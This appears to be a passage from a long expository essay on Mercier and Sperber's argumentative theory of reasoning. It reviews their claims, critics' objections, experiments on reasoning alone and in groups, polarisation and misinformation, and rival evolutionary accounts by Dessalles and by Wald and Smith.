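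People may also start reasoning before anyone has challenged them. Mercier describes someone who broods after quarrelling with their partner, finding one reason after another why the partner was to blame. On this theory, the brooder is preparing for the next quarrel. Mercier and Sperber stress that such preparation is aimed at other people and affects the thinker's own opinion only indirectly, but the effect can be large. Someone who has found ten reasons for an opinion without looking for any against it will probably become surer of it.

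Finally, Mercier and Sperber expected reasoning to lead people toward choices they can easily justify. In an experiment by Itamar Simonson, people chose between a cheap beer and a better, more expensive one. Adding a third beer, which cost more than the better one but was no better in quality, made people more likely to choose the better one. They could now justify choosing it by pointing to a beer that was clearly a worse buy. The effect was stronger when they had to justify their choice.

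Mercier and Sperber think reasoning usually leads to good decisions, because good decisions tend to be easier to defend. Their theory and rival theories predict different outcomes only when the better choice is harder to justify, as when a person prefers the smaller of two chocolates because the larger one is shaped like a cockroach.

Mercier and Sperber grant that other theories also make most of these predictions. They claim that the argumentative theory explains why reasoning has these features, while other theories mostly just describe them. That is an advantage, but the experiments are less decisive than they may look, because a successful prediction is only weak evidence against a rival theory that makes the same one.

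### "Not designed to pursue the truth"

The theory became widely known in a blunter form. In remarks that introduce the interview with Mercier, Haidt said that reasoning "was not designed to pursue the truth" and that it evolved to win arguments. He also said, less memorably, that people can find the flaws in one another's reasoning, and that this is why science works well.

Several scholars who commented on the 2011 paper took it to claim that reasoning evolved only to persuade. Mercier and Sperber replied that this was the misunderstanding they most wanted to correct. They said that reasoning evolved to serve both speakers, who aim to persuade, and listeners, who aim to be well informed. Arguing would make no evolutionary sense, in their view, if listeners could not judge arguments at all. They had written more about producing arguments than about evaluating them because psychologists had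 studied production more.

The reply is fair, since even the paper's abstract says that the function of reasoning is to devise and evaluate arguments. But it describes only listeners as seeking the truth. Mercier and Sperber still held that speakers argue for whatever they benefit from having others believe, whether or not it is true. Haidt's summary is therefore roughly right about people defending a claim but wrong about people deciding whether to accept one.

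The tone had also become more optimistic since 2001, when Sperber wrote that many socially acquired beliefs are probably false even when communication works properly, and that sophistry helps to make argument worthwhile. Ten years later he and Mercier wrote that reasoning improves the amount and quality of the information people share, and they treated misleading arguments as a misuse of reasoning. The two positions are compatible, because people accept many beliefs on trust without hearing any argument, and arguments could improve on trust while still leaving people with many false beliefs. The support for the more optimistic tone came from experiments on groups, not from any change in the evolutionary reasoning.

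### What the 2017 book added

In *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber ask why only humans have reason if it is so useful, and why it so often goes wrong if it evolved to improve our beliefs. Philosophy Now's review of the book quotes their description of reason on the usual view as "a flawed superpower". They argue instead that reason is one specialised mechanism among many, and that it deals with social problems that no other animal faces on the same scale.

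In *Précis of The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber (2019) use a table much like this one to summarise how they expect people to reason.

| | Bias | Quality control |
|---|---|---|
| **Producing reasons** | Biased: people mostly find reasons for their own side | Lazy: people ask little of their own reasons |
| **Evaluating others' reasons** | Unbiased: people accept even unwelcome reasons if they are strong enough | Demanding: only good enough reasons convince people |

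Martin was lazy in the table's sense during the argument over flats, when he saved effort by waiting for Sarah's objection instead of trying to foresee it. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber said that people in successful groups still produce reasons in this biased and lazy way. They said the groups succeed because their members evaluate one another's reasons more objectively.

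In the book, Mercier and Sperber give reason a second function, justifying oneself. Humans cooperate with many non-relatives and choose partners partly by reputation. Someone whose conduct looks foolish or unfair therefore has a strong incentive to explain it, and others have an incentive to judge the explanation. Mercier and Sperber renamed their position "interactionist" because reason now had two social functions.

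Justification is harder to check than argument. Suppose a man leaves a hunt early and says that he saw rain coming. His companions can check the sky and judge whether rain would have been a good reason to leave, but they can't easily find out whether it was why he left. Mercier and Sperber say in *Replies to Critics* (2019) that the reasons people give for their answers generally played no part in producing them. If so, listeners may keep people fairly honest about what counts as a good reason but do little to correct their beliefs about their own motives.

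The book also gives logic a smaller role than most philosophers do. Mercier and Sperber regard it as a rhetorical tool that clarifies the link between premises and conclusion and often exaggerates its strength. For example, Barbara could have told Andy that if Steve goes to New York so often, he must have a girlfriend there, that he does go often, and that he therefore has one. This version is logically valid, but the evidence is no better than before, because all the doubt is now about whether the "if" statement is true. A listener impressed by the form could easily become too confident in the conclusion.

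### From persuasion to truth

If reason evolved for persuasion and self-justification, why should it lead to true beliefs? Mercier and Sperber's answer relies on the role of the audience, and one can reconstruct it in six steps.

1. People give reasons when others will not simply take their word.
2. Listeners gain by accepting true conclusions and lose by accepting false ones, so selection has favoured people who can tell good arguments from bad.
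3. Listeners therefore accept good arguments more often than bad ones, even when they dislike the conclusion.
4. Speakers who want to persuade therefore do better with good arguments than with bad ones.
5. Good arguments have true conclusions more often than bad arguments do.
6. The conclusions that listeners accept are therefore true more often than the claims that speakers make.

The conclusion applies to beliefs that people adopt after hearing someone else's argument, and gives no support to beliefs they reach by collecting reasons on their own. Mercier and Sperber describe the solitary thinker as both judge and advocate. Sperber and colleagues speculate that people who reason alone are imagining a conversation. If so, they get some of the benefit of an audience, but only as far as they can imagine its objections.

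The conclusion is also only a comparison. Suppose again that listeners accept 80 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, but that only 10 claims in 100 are true. They accept 8 true claims and 9 false ones, so 47 per cent of the claims they accept are true. That is far better than the 10 per cent they started with, but it is not reliable. The result depends on how many of the speakers' claims are true as well as on how well listeners judge them.

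Even good arguments can have false conclusions. Early in the twentieth century, geologists argued against Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move, and they were wrong. Mercier and Sperber blame the state of knowledge at the time rather than the geologists' reasoning. They accept that when a problem has no provable answer, we should expect good arguments to win, but they may not lead to the truth.

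### Where listeners' standards come from

The argument assumes that listeners' sense of what makes a good argument depends at least partly on truth. Mercier and Sperber say that most of the arguments people have are about local matters, such as who left the door open or whether to take the bus. A listener who accepts a bad argument about such things may soon find out, for instance by missing the bus, so people's intuitions about them are probably fairly good. But that gives little reason to expect equally good intuitions about the causes of a war, where people who accept a bad argument may never discover their mistake.

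Measuring these standards is also difficult. Psychologists often test whether people prefer strong arguments to weak ones, but they have to decide beforehand which are which, and some commentators on the 2011 paper complained that this makes the result unsurprising. Mercier and Sperber answer that the difference is sometimes plain. In one experiment, researchers tried to persuade students to accept a new exam. Figures showing that graduates of schools with the exam earned more are clearly a better reason than the fact that such exams go back to the ancient Greeks. In harder cases, though, researchers have only their own intuitions, and if most people share a mistake about what makes an argument good, the researchers may well share it too.

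People might also learn their standards from others. *Why reason?* (2018), a review of the book, finds its evolutionary case well made, with a few minor complaints. However, in *Cecilia Heyes on the social tuning of reason*, Sperber quotes Heyes, a psychologist, as convinced that reasoning has a social function but not that genetic evolution adapted it to that function. *The enduring enigma of reason* (2018) also considers how people's social and cultural environment may shape the way they produce and evaluate arguments.

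If listeners learn their standards for judging arguments, they will judge well in some communities and poorly in others. People who grow up where quoting an elder settles every dispute may learn to demand good quotations rather than sound arguments. Mercier and Sperber reply that judging arguments does not generally require teaching. They cite studies in which children as young as two distinguish some strong arguments from weak ones, and similar results from traditional cultures in which adults rarely justify themselves to children. They admit that the children may be treating the reason as a separate piece of information rather than as support for a conclusion. Andy could likewise believe what Barbara says about the visits to New York without seeing how they bear on whether there is a girlfriend.

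### Listeners who share the speaker's bias

Listeners have little reason to look for flaws in an argument when they already accept its conclusion. Mercier and Sperber play this problem down in their 2011 paper, saying that discussion makes like-minded groups more extreme only in artificial situations such as committees and experiments, where people have to debate although they agree. This is hard to believe, because friends who share the same politics can also make each other more extreme. It also fits badly with what the two had written with colleagues a year earlier, that when people who agree argue against absent opponents, polarisation is common and "can lead to fanaticism".

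People who share a goal can still argue usefully about how to reach it. Mercier and Sperber discuss twelve Quakers who campaigned in Britain against slavery. All twelve thought slavery was wrong, so they might have encouraged one another to demand its immediate abolition, which was unrealistic at the time. Instead, they settled on ending the British slave trade. Mercier and Sperber suggest that the Quakers argued well because they disagreed about how to achieve their goal. If so, their discussions tested their plans but not their shared belief. That belief was right, but a group equally sure of something false could plan just as carefully.

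People who disagree about a conclusion can still share a mistake about what supports it. Suppose each listener has a 70 per cent chance of accepting a bad argument that scratched bark proves a leopard has been there. If three listeners judge it independently, the chance that all three accept it is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. If they share the same fallacy, so that either all of them accept it or none does, the chance stays at 70 per cent however many listeners there are.

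In an old puzzle, given here with invented prices, a man buys a horse for £60, sells it for £70, buys it back for £80 and sells it for £90. He makes £10 on each sale, or £20 in all, but some people subtract £10 because they think he lost that much by buying the horse back at a higher price. Laura Macchi and Maria Bagassi found that people who got such a problem wrong did not change their minds on seeing the right calculation, unless the explanation dealt with the source of their error. Mercier and Sperber reply that these people did not discuss the problem in a group, and that their own calculation already included the correct one. They also say that their theory would be in trouble if good arguments failed like this more often than they succeeded.

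People who read an argument they strongly disagree with often come away surer of their own view. Mercier and Sperber attribute this to bias in how people produce counterarguments, which their theory predicts, and not to bias in how they evaluate the argument they read. They may well be right. But if researchers attribute every biased judgement to production, no evidence could show that evaluation is biased. A test of whether evaluation is unbiased has to separate the two, for example by checking whether people can recognise a strong argument against their view before they have had time to answer it.

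### Claims that nobody can check

Sperber and colleagues are much less optimistic about ideas that spread through whole populations. Vigilance works best face to face, where a listener can ask questions and notice when two witnesses contradict each other. A story that passes through many people gets less trustworthy at each step. If each person has a 90 per cent chance of passing it on correctly, it has about a 48 per cent chance (0.9⁷) of surviving seven retellings intact. Yet someone who hears the story from seven people may be surer of it than someone who hears it once, even if all seven got it from the same source.

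Coherence checking also fails when nobody quite knows what a claim means. Sperber and colleagues cite the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's statement that there is no such thing as a sexual relationship. Taken literally, it conflicts with what everyone believes, so an admirer who checked it would have to doubt Lacan. Many admirers avoid this by supposing that the statement has a deeper meaning that Lacan or his authorised interpreters understand. They then hold a belief that no evidence can contradict, because they have not settled what it means.

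Beliefs that people use to show which group they belong to may spread partly because they are hard to check. A plain truth is of little use for this purpose, since outsiders would accept it too. Sperber and colleagues suggest that the ideas with the least value as knowledge may serve it best. In that case, a listener who correctly pointed out a flaw in the group's creed would probably lose friends, whereas the argument from persuasion to truth assumes that listeners gain by accepting truths and rejecting falsehoods.

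Institutions can do some of the checking that individuals can't. Courts let each side question the other's witnesses, and scientists review one another's papers before publication. But other institutions exist to protect a doctrine, and even reviewers who are supposed to judge only a paper's content are often influenced by the author's reputation. Most people can't repeat the reviewers' work, so they have to decide whether to trust the institution, often based on little more than its reputation.

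## Experiments on reasoning alone and in groups

The case for trusting reasoning that evolved to persuade assumes that listeners accept good arguments more often than bad ones. Psychologists have mostly tested this assumption with puzzles, because a puzzle has a provable answer and experimenters can see whether the people who find it convince the rest of their group.

### The card puzzle in groups

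In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave Wason's card puzzle to 143 American undergraduates. Thirty-two of them worked alone, and the others discussed the puzzle in 20 groups of five or six. Nine per cent of those working alone chose the right cards, compared with 75 per cent of the groups.

The simplest explanation is that one member solves the puzzle and the others recognise the solution when they hear it, which psychologists call "truth wins". If 9 per cent of people can solve the puzzle alone, a group of six has about a 43 per cent chance (1 − 0.91⁶) of including at least one of them. The groups did much better than that, which suggests that some found an answer that no member would have found alone. But the 9 per cent comes from three people out of 32, and other experiments have put the figure as high as 20 per cent. At that rate, about 74 per cent of groups would include a solver,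 and recognising that person's solution would be enough to explain the result.

People may not even need to exchange reasons to learn from one another. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (2007), Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu replaced face-to-face discussion of the puzzle with competitive auctions, in which participants had conflicting interests. These participants learned as much as people in ordinary groups and applied what they learned to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to pooled information and to feedback from payoffs. Someone who loses money on a wrong answer has a reason to look for a better one.

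An intellectualist, who holds that reasoning serves to improve a person's own beliefs, can accept all of this. On that view, people should do better when others supply ideas they missed, and they should accept a proof when they see one. It is harder for an intellectualist to explain why people working alone did poorly, although the puzzle gave them little reason to make an effort. Moshman later wrote that groups can also be less rational than their members, and that the quality of a group's arguments depends on its size and circumstances.

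### Arguments or confidence?

A group might simply follow whichever member sounds most confident. In a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek, pairs of people worked on easy math problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right gave that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong.

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested whether arguments change people's minds when there is no sign of how confident the arguer was. They gave 42 students in Paris three trick questions. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the two would cost $1.20 together. The right answer is 5 cents. After answering, the students read a printed justification from an earlier participant.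 Students with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases. Students with the right answer who read an argument for a wrong one changed their minds in none of 35 cases.

The next experiment had 215 participants, recruited online, who were given a puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that nobody can tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The right answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she is not, the married Paul is looking at her. Of the 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 changed it after reading a single argument, and 62 of those could then explain the right answer themselves. None of the 19 people who had solved the puzzle changed their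 minds.

People who have already found a proof are well protected against bad arguments, so their firmness is weak evidence about everyone else. A small control experiment by Trouche and colleagues is more informative. They changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which makes "nobody can tell" the right answer, and showed people the same arguments as before. The argument for "yes" sounded the same but was now invalid, and only 1 of 26 people accepted it.

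People judging an argument alone can therefore be quite discerning, but they are hard to persuade. Three in five of those who got the Linda problem wrong kept their answer after reading a proof. Confidence made little difference, with 42 per cent of the more confident half changing their minds and 36 per cent of the less confident half. People who thought highly of their own reasons were more likely to change their minds than people who did not (46 per cent against 30). Trouche and colleagues suggest that the argument was simple enough for some people to see its force before they started thinking of objections. If they are right, people can evaluate an argument without bias when they have not yet begun to produce arguments of their own.

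Confidence has more chance to sway people when they talk face to face. In a third experiment, Swiss students tried the puzzle about Linda alone and then in groups of three to five, and the share of right answers rose from 22 to 63 per cent. Eleven groups included someone who had already solved it, and all eleven adopted the right answer, although the most confident member had been wrong in four of them. Another group with a solver settled on a different answer, but the researchers left it out because it sensibly argued that a widower may not fit either category.

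Some members seem to have gone along with their group's answer without understanding it. When the students later worked alone on two new puzzles of the same kind, only 31 of the 55 whose groups had been right solved both.

In a fourth experiment, children with the right answer often failed to persuade their groups on one of three arithmetic problems. The participants were 151 French ten-year-olds. On two of the problems, groups that included a child with the right answer adopted it in 14 of 15 cases. On the third, a version of the horse-trading puzzle about a stamp collector, they did so in only 8 of 13. Johnson and Torcivia (1967) had found much the same with pairs of adults. The puzzle takes only addition and subtraction, so the argument was not too difficult. Trouche and colleagues think a child who has solved it may hesitate to contradict somebody who is confidently defending the obvious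 answer. Aramovich and Larson (2013) also found that people who were the only ones in their group with the right answer tended to keep it to themselves if they were unsure, which gave the others no chance to judge the argument for it.

### Beyond Western students

Most of these participants were students or paid online workers in rich countries. In *Evidence for benefits of argumentation in a Mayan indigenous population* (2016), Castelain, Girotto and colleagues report two studies with indigenous Maya in Guatemala. Discussion improved people's answers there too. When reasoning alone, participants showed a myside bias, but when they judged other people's arguments, those for the right answer convinced them more often than those for the wrong one.

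The Maya results make it unlikely that discussion helps only people with Western schooling. They don't show whether the ability to judge arguments evolved or is learned, because Maya children also grow up hearing adults disagree.

Young children are better at judging arguments on some subjects than on others. In one study that Mercier reviews, three-year-olds had to decide which way a dog had gone. They tended to believe a character who had seen the dog go that way over one who merely repeated that it had. In another study, children as old as eight had trouble telling strong arguments from weak ones about an unequal division of resources.

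### Rejecting one's own argument

If reasoning evolved for argument, people should demand more of other people's arguments than of their own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments about the same problems that were presented as other people's, though one was their own.

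Among participants who did not notice that the argument was their own, 56 per cent in one experiment and 58 per cent in the other rejected it, though they had earlier thought it good enough to give. They were more likely to reject it if it supported a wrong answer, so they had become more accurate as well as stricter.

Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that these percentages exclude about half the participants, who noticed the trick and tended to have done well on the problems. Out of 100 participants, only about 28 rejected their own argument without realizing it was their own, and some of those may have been paying little attention. Inattention could explain why people contradicted themselves, but not why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

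This result is harder to explain on the intellectualist view than the success of groups is. People who reason to improve their own beliefs have good reason to catch their own mistakes, but the participants caught theirs only when they thought someone else had made them. An intellectualist could reply that they caught the mistakes because they were looking a second time, like a writer who proofreads a page the next morning. If so, the experiment shows a limit on attention, which may have nothing to do with persuasion.

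### How a counter-intuitive answer spreads

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested whether a correct but counter-intuitive answer to a puzzle can spread beyond a group of four. In large groups, the right answer spread when people could talk, but it spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. In a second set-up, each participant passed the answer on to the next in a chain, and it spread without loss when participants gave arguments for it. Knowing that most people gave the answer did not help it spread, and hearing it from an authority helped very little.

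Stories get less accurate as people repeat them, but someone who understands an argument can repair a garbled version before passing it on. A good argument can also spread even if most listeners reject it. In the puzzle about Linda, 39 per cent of people with the wrong answer accepted a good argument. If everyone who understands that argument explains it to three people who don't, each of them convinces 1.17 others on average, and the answer keeps spreading. If they explain it to only two, the average is 0.78 and the answer dies out.

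The spread of a provable answer through a group does not favour either theory, since people who wanted only to improve their own beliefs would also accept a proof, whatever the majority thought. It also requires arguments that each listener can check alone, and few arguments about medicine or history can be checked that way.

### Questions without a provable answer

Discussion also helps with less clear-cut questions, but not as much. Mercier reviews studies in which it improved lie detection, political and economic forecasts, medical diagnoses and judicial decisions. These gains were roughly 30 per cent or less, whereas groups working on logical puzzles often did two or three times as well as individuals. Part of the difference arises because people who are already right 60 per cent of the time can't triple their score.

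When an answer comes without a proof, listeners also rely more on the speaker's manner. On questions of perception or general knowledge, researchers can predict a group's answer fairly well by combining its members' answers and giving more weight to the confident ones. The reliability of such a group's answer therefore depends on how well its members' confidence matches their accuracy.

Discussion can even lead people away from the right answer if they lack a concept they need. In 1993 Levin and Druyan gave 13-year-olds a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed. (Two points on a spinning record have the same angular speed, though the outer one moves faster.) The children did worse after discussing it. In their 2014 article, Trouche and colleagues argue that, given what the children knew, the more sensible arguments may have favoured the wrong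 answer. Like the geologists who rejected continental drift, the children may have judged the arguments competently and still reached a false conclusion.

### Groups that begin in agreement

In 1970 Myers and Bishop sorted American high-school students by their racial attitudes and had them discuss racial questions with like-minded students. Discussion made the less prejudiced groups less prejudiced and the more prejudiced groups more so. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had about 60 people in Colorado discuss a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, in groups made up of either liberals from Boulder or conservatives from Colorado Springs. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal, the conservatives were more conservative, and the members of each group disagreed less with one another.

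Since the groups moved in opposite directions, they can't all have moved toward the truth, so far as these questions have true answers. But becoming surer after a discussion can be justified. Suppose three friends start with no opinion about a claim, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that makes it twice as likely to be true as false. Each friend should be 67 per cent sure. If they pool their evidence, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, and they should all be 89 per cent sure. If they had all read the same article, however, they should stay at 67 per cent. Friends who share a political outlook probably read many of the same things, and none of them has much motive to ask whether they are counting the same evidence three times.

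The argumentative theory predicts this polarisation, but the intellectualist view also predicts some of it, since pooling evidence is a good way to improve one's beliefs, and people might mistakenly count the same evidence twice. So these experiments are better evidence about when groups are unreliable than about why reasoning evolved.

### Listeners who discount good advice

Listeners can also give too little weight to what others tell them. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) report in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* that when people estimate a number and then see someone else's estimate, they typically move only 20 to 30 per cent of the way toward it.

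How much accuracy people lose through this caution depends on how good the advice is. Suppose that two people's estimates have independent errors, each with an average squared error of 1. Someone who moves a fraction *w* of the way toward the other's estimate then has an average squared error of (1 − *w*)² + *w*². Moving halfway is best and reduces it to 0.5. Moving a quarter of the way reduces it to 0.625, which is three quarters of the possible gain. But if the adviser is exactly right, moving a quarter of the way leaves three quarters of the original error.

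People favour their own estimates over an adviser's, but probably not because they know their own reasons and not the adviser's. Trouche and colleagues asked 99 Americans to estimate life expectancy in eight countries and then showed them what others had supposedly answered. For Brazil, they presented the participant's own estimate as the other person's and told the participant that a different figure was theirs. The 76 people who did not notice favoured the figure they took to be theirs. If they had remembered their reasons, they should have preferred the supposed advice. Three further experiments had similar results, and time pressure did not weaken the preference, so people were probably not inventing reasons for the new figure either.

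Trouche and colleagues conclude that people evolved to discount what others tell them unless they have grounds for trust or hear a good argument. That is plausible, although participants had little reason to suspect a stranger of lying about Brazil. The intellectualist view gives no reason to expect a label alone to sway people. The finding also makes the experiment on rejected arguments harder to interpret, since people who are attached to whatever they think is theirs may reject an argument partly because they think it is someone else's.

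Giving reasons seems to overcome some of this distrust. Mercier and Sperber (2019) expect a speaker's standing to affect how hard listeners try to follow an argument, but not how good they find it once they have made the effort. In an experiment they report, people judged equally strong arguments to be about equally good whether they highly trusted or highly distrusted the source.

### Numeracy and politics

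Distrust can also make people more careful. In *Beware of vested interests*, Gierth and Bromme (2020) describe a table that most people misread.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients who got better** | 98 | 63 |
| **Patients who did not** | 49 | 21 |

One table shows that 98 of 147 patients (67 per cent) recovered on drug A, and 63 of 84 (75 per cent) on drug B. More patients recovered on drug A, but many more took it. Only 30 to 40 per cent of people read such tables correctly, which is worse than guessing, because they focus on the largest number.

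Gierth and Bromme showed people a similar table about chocolate milk and memory, along with a tweet that misread it. People read the table more accurately when a lobbyist for a chocolate milk producer praised the product than when the same lobbyist criticised it. The side taken made no such difference when the speaker was a university scientist or a spokesman for public health insurance, though the spokesman might also have had an interest in the matter. Vigilance improved people's reasoning here only when the motive for deceiving them was obvious.

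If people check numbers only when they are suspicious, skill with numbers might make them more partisan. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) asked 1,111 Americans to interpret tables of data. People who were good with numbers read a table about a skin cream more accurately than others did. With a table about whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns had reduced crime, they were more accurate mainly when the correct reading suited their politics. As a result, the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed most about the handgun ban. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people accept a first impression they like and look harder at one they dislike, but that only the numerate then find the right answer.

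Later studies cast doubt on this. Persson and colleagues (2021) did not find the effect when they repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. The original finding would have been a problem for the intellectualist view because it implied that better reasoners use their skill to protect their opinions. The later studies suggest only that numerical skill does not make partisanship worse, and they don't show that it reduces partisanship.

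### Reflection and open-mindedness

Solitary reflection helps with some problems. In *Metareasoning*, Ball and Richardson (2025) describe two studies in which people thought aloud while answering trick questions. For example, someone with a single match enters a dark room and finds an oil lamp, a newspaper and some wood. Which should they light first? The answer is the match. Most people who answered such questions correctly had reflected on them, and most who fell for the trick had not, as an intellectualist would expect. But in an earlier study of the original questions, including the one about the bat and ball, most people who answered correctly had the right answer from the start, and many others reflected but still got it wrong.

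It is less clear that reflection reduces bias. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, had 274 Americans judge 80 political headlines, and 222 people, mostly British, judge statements about COVID-19 vaccines. Half the items were true, and half of both the true and the false ones favoured each side. The researchers separated people's ability to distinguish true statements from false ones from their readiness to call a statement true. If *H* is the share of true statements a person accepts and *F* the share of false ones, the two measures are

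*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations above or below 50 per cent. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a higher *c* means more reluctance to believe. Hubeny and colleagues measured myside bias by how much higher *c* was for the other side's statements than for one's own side's.

Suppose a Democrat accepts 84 per cent of true headlines and 50 per cent of false ones when they favour Democrats, and 50 per cent of true headlines and 16 per cent of false ones when they favour Republicans. *d′* is about 1 in both cases, so this person distinguishes truth from falsehood equally well for either party. But *c* is −0.5 for the first set and 0.5 for the second, a difference, or bias, of 1. (The participants' average bias was 0.66 for politics and 0.90 for vaccines.) This bias lowers the Democrat's overall accuracy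 only from 69 to 67 per cent, but about three quarters of the falsehoods this person believes favour Democrats.

People who did well on trick questions were better at distinguishing true statements from false ones (correlations of 0.30 in the first study and 0.32 in the second), and so were people who said they valued evidence against their own opinions (0.28 and 0.37). Neither group was reliably less biased. Of the 15 traits that Hubeny and colleagues measured, only the need to belong correlated significantly with myside bias in both studies. People who scored higher on it were slightly less biased (−0.13 and −0.16), but the correlations were no longer significant once the researchers controlled for party or attitude to vaccines.

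On the intellectualist view, reflective people should be better at telling truth from falsehood and less attached to their own side. The reflective participants were better at telling truth from falsehood, but they were no less attached to their own side. The argumentative theory can explain the second result more easily, but the participants were judging statements without any arguments. They may have been checking each statement against what they already believed, which is often sensible and, on most theories of reasoning, would make people favour their own side.

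### Persuasion in online debate

On Reddit's Change My View forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a badge to anyone who changes their mind. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, analysed discussions from a collection of 3,051 posts and 293,297 comments. They used a language model to sort the replies by ten kinds of persuasive strategy and examined which strategies were associated with winning a badge.

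Replies that conceded a point or offered a compromise did best, with a coefficient of 0.86 in the statistical model, followed by those that showed empathy (0.39). Replies that attacked the other person's assumptions were associated with failure (−0.37), and those that changed the subject did even worse (−0.48). Replies that used logic and evidence did slightly worse than others (−0.16).

This is only weak evidence against the idea that good arguments win. Freeborn and colleagues recorded whether a reply used logic and evidence, not whether it used them well, so bad arguments would count as well as good ones. Logical reasoning was also the most common strategy. People may concede more when they and the poster already nearly agree, in which case the concession did not cause the change of mind. A listener can also reasonably give more credit to a speaker who admits the weak points in their own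 case, since a speaker with a strong myside bias would have left them out.

People who post on the forum have volunteered to hear the other side, so it is probably a favourable setting for evaluating arguments. But a badge shows only that a poster changed their mind. To learn whether posters judge arguments reliably, researchers would have to compare how often they give up true opinions with how often they give up false ones.

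## Rival accounts of why reasoning evolved, 2011 to 2026

People tend to favour their own side when they think alone, and they often reason better when others can respond. Several accounts of why reasoning evolved explain this pattern, but they differ on whether reasoning evolved to produce true beliefs or produces them by accident. Some of these accounts first appeared as replies to Mercier and Sperber, whose 2011 article was published with commentaries by other researchers.

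### Arguing to show off

In *Reasoning as a lie detection device*, one of those commentaries, Jean-Louis Dessalles agrees that reasoning evolved for argument but asks what argument is for. He takes Mercier and Sperber to say that it improves the knowledge people share. He objects that selection does not act on groups and that shared knowledge is not a trait of any individual. He adds that argument must benefit both speakers and listeners, because neither would take part without benefiting.

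Dessalles proposes that reasoning evolved because people who argue well gain status. In his account, people first learned to expose liars by noticing contradictions in their stories, and doing this in public showed that they were hard to fool. Anyone accused of a contradiction then needed to explain it away. Suppose a hunter says he saw the herd cross the ford at dawn, and a companion recalls him saying that he slept until mid-morning. The hunter answers that he woke at dawn, saw the herd and went back to sleep. The companion has shown a sharp memory and the hunter has recovered his standing, but nobody has checked whether the herd crossed the ford. For Dessalles, better knowledge is at most a side effect of such contests.

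Dessalles's best evidence is ordinary conversation. People speak about 16,000 words a day, and he believes that most of this is argument, much of it about trivial matters. Arguing about trivial matters would be a strange way to share useful knowledge, but people can compete over any subject. He also notes that people argue one step at a time, by finding a contradiction, trying to remove it and then looking for another. Chess programs compare many moves at once where they can, which is a better way to find the right answer. The second point is weak, because people can say only one thing at a time and can't keep much in mind, whatever their purpose in arguing.

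Mercier and Sperber reply that people show off with almost any ability, including running and fighting, and that these abilities impress others because they are useful for something else. They add that people usually offer the first passable argument that comes to mind, whereas someone trying to impress would look for a better one. Reasoning, they write, is "more like a crow's than a peacock's tail". This is a good reply about producing arguments, but it does less to answer Dessalles on criticism, since catching someone in a contradiction can be impressive even when done plainly.

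If Dessalles is right, people should be good at finding errors that an audience will recognise. Suppose a plan for crossing a river contains a trivial slip that 90 listeners in 100 would notice at once, and a serious flaw that only 30 would understand. A critic who wants to impress the audience will mention the slip. Such a critic also has little reason to check their own story for flaws before others do, and a false story that never contradicts itself will survive.

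### Hunting for answers in a pack

In *Collectivized Intellectualism*, Wald and Smith reply that Dessalles assumes one person already has the knowledge and gives it away, but people who reason together may reach an answer that none of them had at the start. Wald and Smith compare joint reasoning to wolves hunting in a pack. Each wolf hunts to feed itself and its offspring, but it can catch larger prey with others than alone. Joint hunting helps each wolf, so selection can favour it without favouring anything that benefits the pack at the individual's expense.

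They agree with intellectualists that reasoning evolved to improve the individual's beliefs and decisions, and with Mercier and Sperber that it evolved to work in company. In company, people can divide up the search for arguments and catch one another's mistakes. Catching mistakes matters most in long arguments, because an early error affects everything after it. If each step of a ten-step argument has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument is, as before, sound only about 60 per cent of the time. If a partner catches four out of five errors, those figures rise to 99 per cent for each step and about 90 per cent for the whole argument. But a partner who tends to make the same mistakes will catch far fewer.

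The comparison with wolves is imperfect because each wolf gets less meat when more wolves share a carcass, whereas any number of people can use the same answer. This makes joint reasoning more rewarding than joint hunting, but also makes it easier to let others do the thinking. Wald and Smith suggest that people who contribute gain a reputation for wisdom, while those who don't lose standing. This is close to Dessalles's explanation of why people speak. Status may well motivate speakers, even if groups reward good arguers because they help everyone decide.

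Wald and Smith can also explain myside bias. Someone who is a little too sure of an opinion will build the best case for it, so a group whose members start with different opinions will hear a good case for each. They credit the philosopher Neil Levy with noting that overconfident people also stay independent of the group and pursue unpopular ideas for longer. These habits harm a person who thinks alone, just as adaptations for pack hunting might make a wolf worse at hunting by itself.

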